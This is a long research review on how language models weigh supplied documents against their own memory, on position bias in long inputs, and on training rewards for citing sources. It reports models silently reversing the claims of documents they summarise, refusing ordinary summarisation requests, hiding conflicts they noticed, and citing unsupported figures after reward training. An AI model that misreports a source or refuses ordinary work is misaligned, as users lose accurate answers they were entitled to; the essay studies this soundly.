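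The case for following a document is strongest when the document creates the facts it states. The notice period in a contract is whatever the parties agreed to, so the terms of other contracts are not evidence against it. The case is weaker for a news report or a medical guideline, which can be wrong about what it describes.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) base the decision on the type of request instead. They want a model to report faithfully when someone asks what a document claims, but to intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. Many requests fall in between. "How much notice do we have to give?" is a question about what the company should do, but the answer is in the contract.

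Departing from a document is also dangerous when the document is better than the model's memory. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from supplied clinical texts. In testing, Gemma 3n contradicted those texts 91 times and Gemma 4 did so 51 times. The developers link this weakness to dangerous answers that Gemma 3n gave in another test.

### The case for weighing

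On the other view, a good model weighs a document against what it knows and sometimes departs from the document, because documents can be outdated or false, and some people plant false ones. The premise that the user chose the source is also false for many RAG systems, where a search chose it. Wu, Wu and Zou's *ClashEval* cites Google's AI summaries, which in 2024 recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages.

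Strict grounding also gives no guidance when the documents contradict each other. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) argues that the right behaviour depends on the type of conflict. It distinguishes answers that have changed over time from conflicting opinions or research results. If a search returns both an expired contract and its replacement, the model should use the replacement. If it returns two studies that disagree, the model should report both, because choosing one would hide the dispute.

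Users seem to want a model to weigh outside information rather than always accept it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 299 US users about three principles: a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than an unreliable one, change it more when a claim brings the answer closer to the truth, and keep a correct answer when a false claim contradicts it. Most participants agreed with all three and said they would trust a model less if it broke them. But they were judging general principles about outside information, and might answer differently about a contract they had uploaded themselves.

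The same study gives a reason to doubt that models can judge how much weight to give a claim. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site gave a different figure, and measured how far its answer moved. The models did little better than chance at giving more weight to reliable sites or to claims that improved their answers. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at favouring claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later ones may do better.

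### ClashEval's two error rates

ClashEval measures how well a model chooses between a document's answer and its own. GPT-4o wrote 1,294 questions from web pages on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document, which gave its "prior" answer, and then with an excerpt that contained either the correct answer or a corrupted version of it.

The corruptions ranged from subtle to absurd. The researchers multiplied doses and other numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They altered names at three levels, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

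The benchmark defines two kinds of error:

context bias = *P*(answer is wrong | document is wrong, prior is right)

prior bias = *P*(answer is wrong | document is right, prior is wrong)

GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases where its prior answer was right, but kept its wrong prior answer in 4.1% of the cases where the document was right. For Claude Opus, the best of the six models from 2024, the rates were 31.3% and 4.2%. The definitions also count answers that match neither source, which added another 6 to 10 points for these two models. The models were less likely to follow a document when its figure was further from the correct value, and when they had given their prior answer with a higher probability.

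A model can do well on one rate and badly on the other. The table shows two invented models, each given 100 wrong documents that contradict a correct prior and 100 correct documents that contradict a wrong prior. Every answer matches either the document or the prior.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong document | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Keeps its own wrong answer | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
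| Errors if the answer should be true | 64 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Errors if the answer should match the document | 44 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

Model Y makes fewer errors than Model X if the aim is a true answer, but almost three times as many if the aim is to report what the document says. How often a model keeps its own wrong answer despite a correct document measures neglect of the document, as in case C. Those answers are errors under either aim. The two aims differ only when the document is wrong, where strict grounding would count Model X's 60 answers as correct reports.

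Even if only accuracy matters, the better model depends on how often documents are wrong. ClashEval deliberately includes many corrupted documents, and Wu, Wu and Zou warn that its rates don't describe ordinary use. If the document were wrong in 5% of disagreements, Model X would make about 7 errors per 100 disagreements and Model Y about 39. Model Y would make fewer errors than Model X only if the document were wrong in more than 42% of disagreements.

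The researchers' remedy shows the same trade-off. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the different ranges of the two probabilities, and used the answer given without the document when it ranked higher. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its rate of following wrong documents fell from about 61% to 21%, but its rate of keeping its own wrong answer when the document was correct rose from about 4% to 17%. (The paper reports half these rates because it divides each count by the total number of questions in both groups.) A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this roughly fourfold increase in neglect of correct documents.

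### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour when the task changes but the conflict between the model's belief and the passage stays the same. They used questions with two documented answers, found which one a model believed, and gave it a passage that supported the other. For example, one passage indicates that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, and another points to fields such as IT and medicine. If a model believes the answer is fishing and receives the IT passage, the right answer depends on its instructions. It should answer IT if told to use only the passage, fishing if told to ignore it, and both if told to combine it with its own knowledge.

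A conflict between the passage and the model made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it lowered the performance of all six models in the other tasks. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2, the newest model, was about 31 points less accurate if the passage absurdly contradicted it than if the passage agreed with it. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.

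So the same model relied on memory when it had to use the passage, and on the passage when it had to use memory. Reducing one error can make the other worse. When the researchers added an explanation of why the contradicting claim was right, models got better at answering from the passage but worse at answering from memory.

A question about a notice period most resembles the task in which the model may use only the passage. But GPT-5.2's 31-point gap on that task came from absurd passages, and a 45-day notice period isn't absurd.

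### When the user says which source comes first

If the right policy depends on the user, the user can state it as an instruction. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such instructions with documents that agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or were irrelevant. When the documents agree with memory, all three instructions lead to the same answer. The table shows the other cases.

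| Instruction | Document contradicts memory | Documents are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | The document's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context first | The document's answer | The remembered answer |
| Memory first | The remembered answer | The remembered answer |

The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on three sets of questions. A model got credit for a question only if it was right in all nine combinations of instruction and document. No model reached 50% on any set, and the smaller Llama model scored close to zero. The standard is demanding, since a model with a 90% chance of being right in each combination, independent of the others, would score only 39%.

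The same instruction also affected the two model families differently. On one question set, when a document contradicted memory, the Qwen models were up to almost 20 points more accurate under "context only" than under the looser instructions, while the Llama models were up to 10 points less accurate. When the document was correct and agreed with memory, "context only" lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by up to 12 points. In a sample of such errors, 84% to 92% were answers of "I don't know".

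These models date from 2024. The five newer models in *Three Regimes* almost always followed an instruction to answer only from the document, though each document was a single sentence. So it is worth telling a current model which source to follow, but a company should check that its model does so when documents are long.

A developer can also build the choice into the software. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models the same question and text under a "strict" instruction to follow the text or a "truth" instruction to treat it as possibly misleading. Their method adjusts the probability of each next token:

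*p*(final) ∝ *p*(user's prompt) × (*p*(context) / *p*(memory))^λ

Here *p*(context) comes from a run that must follow the text, and *p*(memory) from runs without it. λ favours the text when positive and memory when negative. The method starts with a 90% preference for the text in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts λ based on how confident and reliable each source appears. For some models and datasets, it raised the share of true answers recovered when the texts were misleading by up to 65 points over ordinary RAG. It needs access to token probabilities, and someone still has to choose the mode.

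### Open and silent departures

A model's answer can contradict a contract and still report what the contract states. If a clause sets 45 days and the model would answer 30 without it, four answers are possible.

| | Mentions the disagreement | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives the contract's figure** | "The contract states 45 days, which is unusual." | "45 days." |
| **Gives the usual figure** | "Probably 30 days. The contract states 45, but that may be an error." | "30 days." |

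Three of these answers mention the 45 days, and only the one that gives "30 days" without comment omits the clause. The answer that calls 45 days unusual clearly took the clause into account, so a test that counts it as neglect does not correctly measure whether the model used the document.

Zahraei and colleagues build part of this distinction into their scoring. They wrote 940 pairs of short reports and asked models to summarise them. The reports in each pair differ only in the main claim, which the model accepts in one version and rejects in the other. A faithful summary passes, with or without a separate disclaimer. Failures include weakening "confirmed" to "claims", refusing to summarise, and silently reversing the claim, which the researchers rank as the worst. All 22 models and training versions were less faithful to claims they rejected than to claims they accepted, by 3.8 to 32.3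 percentage points.

Those gaps include both disclosed and silent departures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related reports it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. One version of the open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time. Users who see a refusal can read the report themselves, but they have no reason to check it when they get a reversed summary. On real health posts, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim, and models mostly weakened the claims instead.

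Telling a model to stick strictly to its documents can make it drop honest disclaimers. When Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, most became more faithful, but five became less so. Gemma-3 12B had often passed the test by reporting a claim and adding a separate disclaimer. With the instruction, its faithfulness on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26 points. A company that wants the contract's figure should therefore ask for it without forbidding comments.

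In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often models disclose a conflict between a document and what they know, whether or not they follow the document. They gave five recent models false documents that contradicted facts the models had shown they knew. In a multiple-choice test with a short written justification, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The responses that didn't mention it most often gave the document's false answer. Under strict grounding, such a response correctly reports the document, but it doesn't warn the user about the conflict.

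Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. In a second experiment with realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Warnings would have helped most with the plausible documents, because readers are least likely to catch those errors on their own.

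### What a test has to settle in advance

Before the first run, a tester has to decide which source the model should follow and whether an answer passes if it points out that the sources disagree. For the notice period, the model should follow the contract, so any answer that gives 45 days should pass, whether or not it mentions the disagreement. An answer that recommends 30 days but mentions the 45 needs its own category, because the reader can see the conflict but may still act on the wrong number. The model's instructions should include the same rule. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the model guesses what the tester wants.

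The judge must also be given the rule, and even then may not apply it. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave a model a passage that recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The model reported the advice accurately, but the GPT-4o judge marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, the judge agreed with human raters less than the raters agreed with each other (0.79 compared with 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

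A poor judge can exaggerate how often models depart from their documents. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn true, false and fictional data into text in four languages. A judge that agreed well with human raters scored the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those from true data. A less suitable judge would have made the gap look larger. The small gap fits the finding in *Task Matters* that conflict matters little when the model mainly has to reproduce its input.

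Evidence could settle some of the dispute between strict grounding and weighing. Researchers could collect real cases from contract tools, medical assistants and web search in which a document contradicts a model's memory, and have experts decide which was right. If contracts are wrong in 1% of such cases and web pages in 30%, a model should probably follow contracts more closely than web pages. Weighing helps only if a model departs mainly from documents that are wrong, and the same cases would show whether it does.

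Another useful study would show people the four answers about their own contracts and record what they do next. If readers handle a disclosed disagreement well, both sides could accept an answer that reports what the document says and adds the doubt. The models that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes reported a conflict in documents written from correct answers. The study would therefore also have to include false warnings, because readers who see many of them may stop checking the real ones.

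## Whether the middle of a long input is still overlooked

A model can miss a clause even when nothing in its memory contradicts it. In case B, the model received page 34 but failed to use it, possibly because of the page's position in the input. Since 2023, many researchers have believed that models do worst with text in the middle of a long input. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this is still true. In one, moving the key document changed the largest models' accuracy in English by only two or three points. In the other, some models lost as many as 94 points. The studies moved different things, which probably explains much of the difference.

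### The 2023 study

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search tool ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and asked all 2,655 questions again each time.

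The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the key passage. The last column shows accuracy with no passages at all.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
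| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5 was more accurate when the key passage came near the start or end of the input than when it came in the middle. With the key passage in tenth place, the model did slightly worse than with no passages. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told the model to use only the passages, which left it less free to answer from memory when it overlooked the right one.

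The effect was much smaller in two of the other models, Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, which varied by only four or five points. The drop of more than 20 points that later papers often cite was measured in GPT-3.5. The inputs were also short by current standards. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens, or one or two PDF pages by Anthropic's estimate.

GPT-3.5 could answer 56% of the questions without any documents, so some of its correct answers when the passage was in the middle probably came from memory. Its use of the passage may therefore have fallen more than its accuracy did.

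Liu and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve when they chose the other passages at random, and when they shuffled the passages and told the model the order was random. A version of GPT-3.5 with a window four times as large scored almost the same at every position. Putting the question both before and after the text let this version find any entry in a list of 300 random codes, where its accuracy had fallen as low as 45.6% without the repeated question, but it barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

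The U-shape didn't always appear in later tests. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input. With long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. A company that moved every important clause to page 1 because of the 2023 study could have made its results worse.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) disputes some authors' conclusion that software should drop the middle when a text is too long, because a model may still use text that is hard to use. If a model finds a clause in the middle 54% of the time, deleting the clause reduces that to 0%.

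### Moving the document

Anyone can run the test that Liu and colleagues used:

1. Choose a set of documents and a question whose answer appears in only one of them.
2. Put that document first and ask the question.
3. Move it to other positions and ask again, leaving the question and the other documents unchanged.
4. Repeat this with many questions and calculate the accuracy at each position.
5. Subtract the lowest accuracy from the highest.

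In symbols, if *A*(*k*) is the accuracy with the key document in position *k*, the gap is

Δ = max *A*(*k*) − min *A*(*k*)

For GPT-3.5 with 20 passages, Δ is 22.0 points (75.8 − 53.8). Some researchers compare only the end with the middle, which gives 9.4 points (63.2 − 53.8) for the same answers. So one paper may report a much larger gap than another because it used a different formula, not because the models differ.

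Δ also tends to be above zero by chance. A model with no position bias will still get a few more questions right at some positions than at others, and Δ is calculated from the highest and lowest scores. A gap of two points on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence of bias.

The tester could move the contract's notice clause to pages 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in turn, correcting the clause numbers and cross-references each time. The clause should set an unusual period, such as 52 days, so that the model can't supply the figure from memory. The tester also has to confirm that the model receives the whole contract, because the software can cut the part that now contains the clause.

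### Two explanations

One explanation is that the structure of these models favours the beginning and end of a text. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, proves that this restriction produces a bias before any training.

An untrained model weights tokens equally, so each layer replaces a token with the average of itself and all the tokens before it. In a text of four tokens, each contributes 25% to the last one after one layer. After two layers, the shares are 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from the first token to the last. The first token's share grows because the first layer has already mixed it into all the others, which the second layer then averages.

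Each layer also carries forward the token's previous state and adds the new average to it. If the two count equally, the shares after two layers become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The last token's share rises because part of its state passes through the layers directly, so the shares form a U, higher at both ends than in the middle.

For a long text and *H* layers, without the carried-forward part, the influence of a token on the final one is proportional to

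(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

where *x* is the token's position, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The value grows without limit towards the start. Carrying the old state forward adds a spike at the very last token.

Chowdhury checked the theory on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, with an input of 2,048 tokens. The predicted and measured influence ranked the positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Removing the model's position encoding, which marks where each token is, made almost no difference. Before training, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one, and training raised this to about 1,000 times.

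"Influence" here means how much a small change to a token would alter the model's final state, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it measures whether the model answers correctly. The spike at the end also covers only one token, usually part of the question or the formatting after it, so the theory alone can't explain why a model does well with the last document. In the trained model, the advantage had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the text, so training must have played a part.

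Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer relied on attention compared with the state it carried forward, and used this to predict the influence of each position. The distance between prediction and measurement averaged 0.09, against 0.62 for an earlier theory that ignored the carried-forward state. When they strengthened or weakened attention, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about influence in trained models, although the main tests used only 256 tokens. They leave the link between influence and wrong answers for future work.

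The other explanation is that models learn the bias from the tasks they are trained on. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper with the main title *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Some models had to repeat the whole list in any order, and others only the last few items. The first group recalled nearly everything but tended to begin at the start of the list, and the second group was better with items nearer the end. When GPT-2 models had to do both tasks, they recalled items near the start and end of the list more accurately than those in the middle. A larger Llama model still recalled nearly every item, but began its answers from either end of the list.

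*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) also attributes the problem to training that doesn't teach models that a crucial fact can appear anywhere in the input. Training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens made it lose much less information from the middle, so the structural bias isn't a fixed limit.

The two explanations are compatible. Salvatore and colleagues found that the preference for the start also appeared in another type of model that reads in one direction, but not in one that reads the whole list in both directions. The preference seems to require both one-way reading and a task that rewards remembering everything. Structure can't easily explain why models that share it behave differently. In Liu's tests, the smallest Llama 2 model favoured only text near the end, whereas the two larger ones favoured both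 the start and the end over the middle.

An experiment on two older 7-billion-parameter models suggests that skewed attention is only part of the problem. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested sorting, which moves the documents that received the most attention to the end of the input. For the model with the stronger bias, one round of sorting raised accuracy from 36% to 47%, and correcting the attention scores for position raised it further to 56%. Five rounds without the correction reached 71%. An automated research system ran the experiment and wrote most of the paper. It tuned the correction on the test questions, which would tend to inflate the 56% figure, so the finding that one corrected round did worse than five uncorrected rounds is more believable than the size of the correction's benefit.

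### Twenty documents in 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Liu's test in October with newer models and four languages. It used 500 questions per language, each with 20 documents, and put the key document in the same five positions as Liu's test. The table shows Δ in percentage points for some of the models, run without extended reasoning.

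| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did best with the key document at the beginning or end, but they did only slightly worse with it in the middle. In English, a gap of two points is about ten answers out of 500, and some of that is probably chance.

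The test was easier than Liu's in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random and a model could often recognise the key document by its topic alone. This can't account for the whole improvement, since Liu's models were also less accurate with the key document in the middle when the other documents were random. But the small gaps are weak evidence of how a model performs when it has to choose among similar passages.

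The DeepSeek models had even flatter curves when they reasoned at length before answering, and the paper calls such models nearly immune to position bias. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had missed the most relevant document. But these were questions on which reasoning produced more correct answers across the five positions, so they better explain why it improved accuracy than why it flattened the curve.

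Position can affect accuracy more in a short input than in a long one. When the same team moved the correct choice among options A to D in a multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese varied by 20.8 points. With 20 documents in Chinese, it varied by only 2.7 points.

### A maths problem among maths problems

In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues reported far larger drops in accuracy in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They gave nine models a school maths problem along with other text, and compared accuracy when the problem was in the middle of the input and when it was at the end. The other text was either similar problems, with or without worked solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news sites. The inputs were 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each result came from 50 problems.

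The table shows how many points each model lost at 64,000 tokens when the problem moved from the end to the middle. A minus sign means the model did better in the middle. The tests with unrelated prose covered the five older models.

| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 88 | 32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 88 | 94 | −2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 34 | 48 | 14 |
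| Kimi k2.5 | 6 | 36 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 32 | 54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | −2 | 50 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | −2 | 34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 4 | 18 | – |

On solved problems, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle as at the end. On unsolved problems, all four lost accuracy at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Three of the four were using extended reasoning, but unlike in Li's test, it didn't prevent these losses.

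In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. A model could have copied the answer if the surrounding problems were printed with solutions, but if they were unsolved, there was no answer to copy and it had probably solved the wrong problem. In that case, the model did use text from the middle of its input, but not the text the researchers wanted it to use.

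Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving the problem in the middle and adding a copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. Repeating the problem in the middle helped less consistently. MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy rose from 22% to 70%, while Qwen 2.5-7B's stayed at 4%. The models could apparently solve the problem, but adding a copy at the end largely recreates the easy version of the test. It therefore doesn't show that they used the copy in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully or almost fully restored accuracy for two of the four models tested and left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

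### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is that Li's question always stood at the end and only the evidence moved, while in Zhang's test the question moved too, because a maths problem contains its own question. The model therefore had to work out which of many problems to solve, and the last one before its answer was a natural choice. When the target problem was in the middle of an 8,000-token input, surrounded by solved problems, all of Qwen's wrong answers matched the answer to the last surrounding problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when the surrounding problems are unsolved, they can't fully separate an effect of position from confusion with similar questions.

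Zhang also surrounded the right problem with similar ones that could be mistaken for it, which was rarely true of Li's random documents. With unrelated prose at 64,000 tokens, three of the five older models had gaps of two points or less, in line with Li's results. Qwen 2.5-7B lost about 30 points in unrelated prose at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens but only four at 8,000, so length alone seems to make the middle harder for that model to use.

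Input length has a less clear effect on the newer models. Among unsolved problems, the four newer models lost an average of 36 points at 8,000 tokens, 35 at 32,000 and 39 at 64,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more at 8,000 than at 64,000. Because most of the loss was already present at 8,000 tokens, longer inputs may not explain why the drops in Zhang were larger than those in Li, where the 20 documents probably came to a few thousand tokens.

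The tasks also differed, since Li's models had to find and repeat a fact, while Zhang's had to do several steps of arithmetic. Zhang's models could do the arithmetic, as they solved 82% to 100% of the problems when these were at the end of a 64,000-token input. Solving a problem in the middle of a long text may still be harder than copying a name from there, but neither study tested both tasks on the same text.

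Zhang's figures are also less precise. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 76% of one set of problems placed in the middle of unsolved ones and 90% of another set, so its true loss could easily be much smaller than the measured 22 points. Chance could explain many of the smaller drops, though not a fall from 96% to 8%. Among solved problems, only six of the 27 drops were statistically significant under the team's strict test.

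Li's study is therefore evidence that large current models can find a fact almost equally well anywhere in a set of 20 largely unrelated documents. Zhang's study is evidence that models often solve the wrong problem when the right one is surrounded by similar problems, but it is only weak evidence that they would overlook a clause when the question comes at the end.

The 40-page contract shares features with both tests. It resembles Zhang's test in length, and also in content, because a contract may set periods for payment, delivery and repairs as well as for notice. But as in Li's test, the company asks its question outside the contract and wants a figure the text states directly. A company can keep that advantage by putting the question after the contract instead of in a note halfway through it.

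### When length matters and position doesn't

A longer input can also make models less accurate at every position, with no particular weakness in the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question about it, using eight input lengths and 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, but the position of the sentence made no notable difference.

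The decline was faster when the question and the sentence had less in common in meaning. It also grew when similar but wrong sentences were added. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and an added sentence gave advice from a college professor. Even one such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. This agrees with Zhang's finding that similar text causes trouble, and here the question stayed in the same place.

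In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about earlier conversations. They received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't give the necessary dates, but the dates were there. This is the same kind of failure as case B, but less dangerous because the user has a reason to check.

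Position did matter in another of the study's tasks. The models had to copy a long series of one repeated word that had a single different word somewhere in it, and they most often placed that word correctly when it came early. So the same models can show a position effect in one task but not in another.

Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software. The company benefits if developers decide to search for a few relevant passages instead of sending whole documents. The team published its code, so others can check the results, and the finding that position made little difference doesn't obviously help Chroma sell its software. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how much newer ones have improved.

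### What developers report

The results that developers publish with their models may not show whether the middle of a long input is still overlooked. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the official material for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for seven families of long-context tests. None of the four developers included any of these in their main results tables. By contrast, coding and agent tests appeared in 20 of the 28 places where the researchers looked for them.

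Some long-context results did appear elsewhere. DeepSeek reported a score of 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, but for the base model rather than the finished product. GLM-5.1's developer reported results on three of the tests, but for a smaller model it had used to choose a design.

The audit covered four Chinese developers, so it doesn't show what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI report. It also left out two newer tests described in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*. In MRCR v2, a model must reproduce one particular reply from a conversation containing several identical requests, and in GraphWalks it must trace connections through a long list. A developer may also have dropped an older test because it had become too easy. Hong and colleagues note that models already scored almost perfectly on the best-known test, in which they must find a single sentence hidden in a long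 text.

A high overall score on any of these tests could hide poor accuracy in the middle of the input. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly when the evidence is in the first or last fifth of the text, and 78% when it is anywhere else, its average is 86%. Another model could score 86% at every position. A company can't tell the two models apart unless the developer reports accuracy by position. Of the 11 long-context benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined, only two made position a main part of the design, and both mostly test retrieval.

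### An experiment that would settle it

A joint experiment would use the same models and the same invented facts throughout, and change one thing at a time:

| What changes | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Position of the evidence | Ten places, evenly spaced |
| Length | 3,000, 64,000 and 500,000 tokens |
| Surrounding text | Unrelated, on the same topic, or nearly identical with different figures |
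| Task | Find the notice period, or calculate the agreement's last day from it |
| Position of the question | Always at the end, or beside the evidence |

Each question should appear in every version so that researchers can compare a model's answers to it. If 10% of answers changed at random between two positions, 50 questions would measure the difference to within about nine percentage points, and 1,000 questions to within about two. Testing every combination would take 360,000 answers per model, so a team would probably start with three positions and add more where it found a gap.

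Researchers also need to vary the layout of the prompt. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared models with different internal designs on the same ten documents, and found that changing the layout could alter the position curve as much as changing the type of model. These results are exploratory, but they suggest that researchers who test only one layout could mistake an effect of that layout for a property of the model.

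If accuracy dropped sharply only when the question moved with the evidence, Zhang's result would mainly be about models choosing the wrong task, and people who ask at the end could largely ignore it. It would be more worrying if accuracy dropped among nearly identical clauses even with the question at the end, because models could then make the same mistakes on ordinary contracts. If accuracy fell equally at every position as the text grew, moving the clause wouldn't help the company, and it should send fewer pages.

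## Training models to use their sources

A company can work around missed clauses by sending the model fewer pages, and a developer may be able to train the model to miss fewer of them. The last disputed question is whether training can penalise a model for ignoring a document when its answer is correct anyway, as in case D, where the model's default answer of 30 days happens to match the contract.

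Most of the studies on this question use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to one question, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the reward depends only on the question, the documents and the words of the answer, identical answers get identical rewards. When all eight answers in a group are "30 days", every advantage is zero, even if the model took the figure from the clause for some of them and remembered it for others. Training can distinguish reading from remembering only when they produce differently worded answers.

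### Rewarding correct answers

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 90 of 100 training contracts set a period of 30 days, a model that always answers 30 earns 0.90 on average. A model that reads every contract but misreads 12% of the clauses earns 0.88, so this reward slightly favors always answering 30 over reading the contracts.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its use of evidence look worse while its answers improve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical guidelines and research abstracts, list its evidence with citations, and answer exam questions. This reward raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose citation didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The rise was almost the same in a 14-billion-parameter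 model.

In one case the model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a diabetic patient with a previous heart attack. It then added from memory that drugs in empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The answer earned the full reward, even though the trial found a 14% reduction in those events and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't always do this damage. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on questions with supplied texts, rewarding agreement with the correct answer. A judge model then estimated faithfulness, meaning how well the texts supported each reasoning step. The 1.7B model's score on questions that combine several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while its faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Faithfulness also fell in the 8B model, from 78.3 to 76.1, but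 rose slightly in the 4B model. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested were also trained mainly to answer correctly, and the way they cited changed little.

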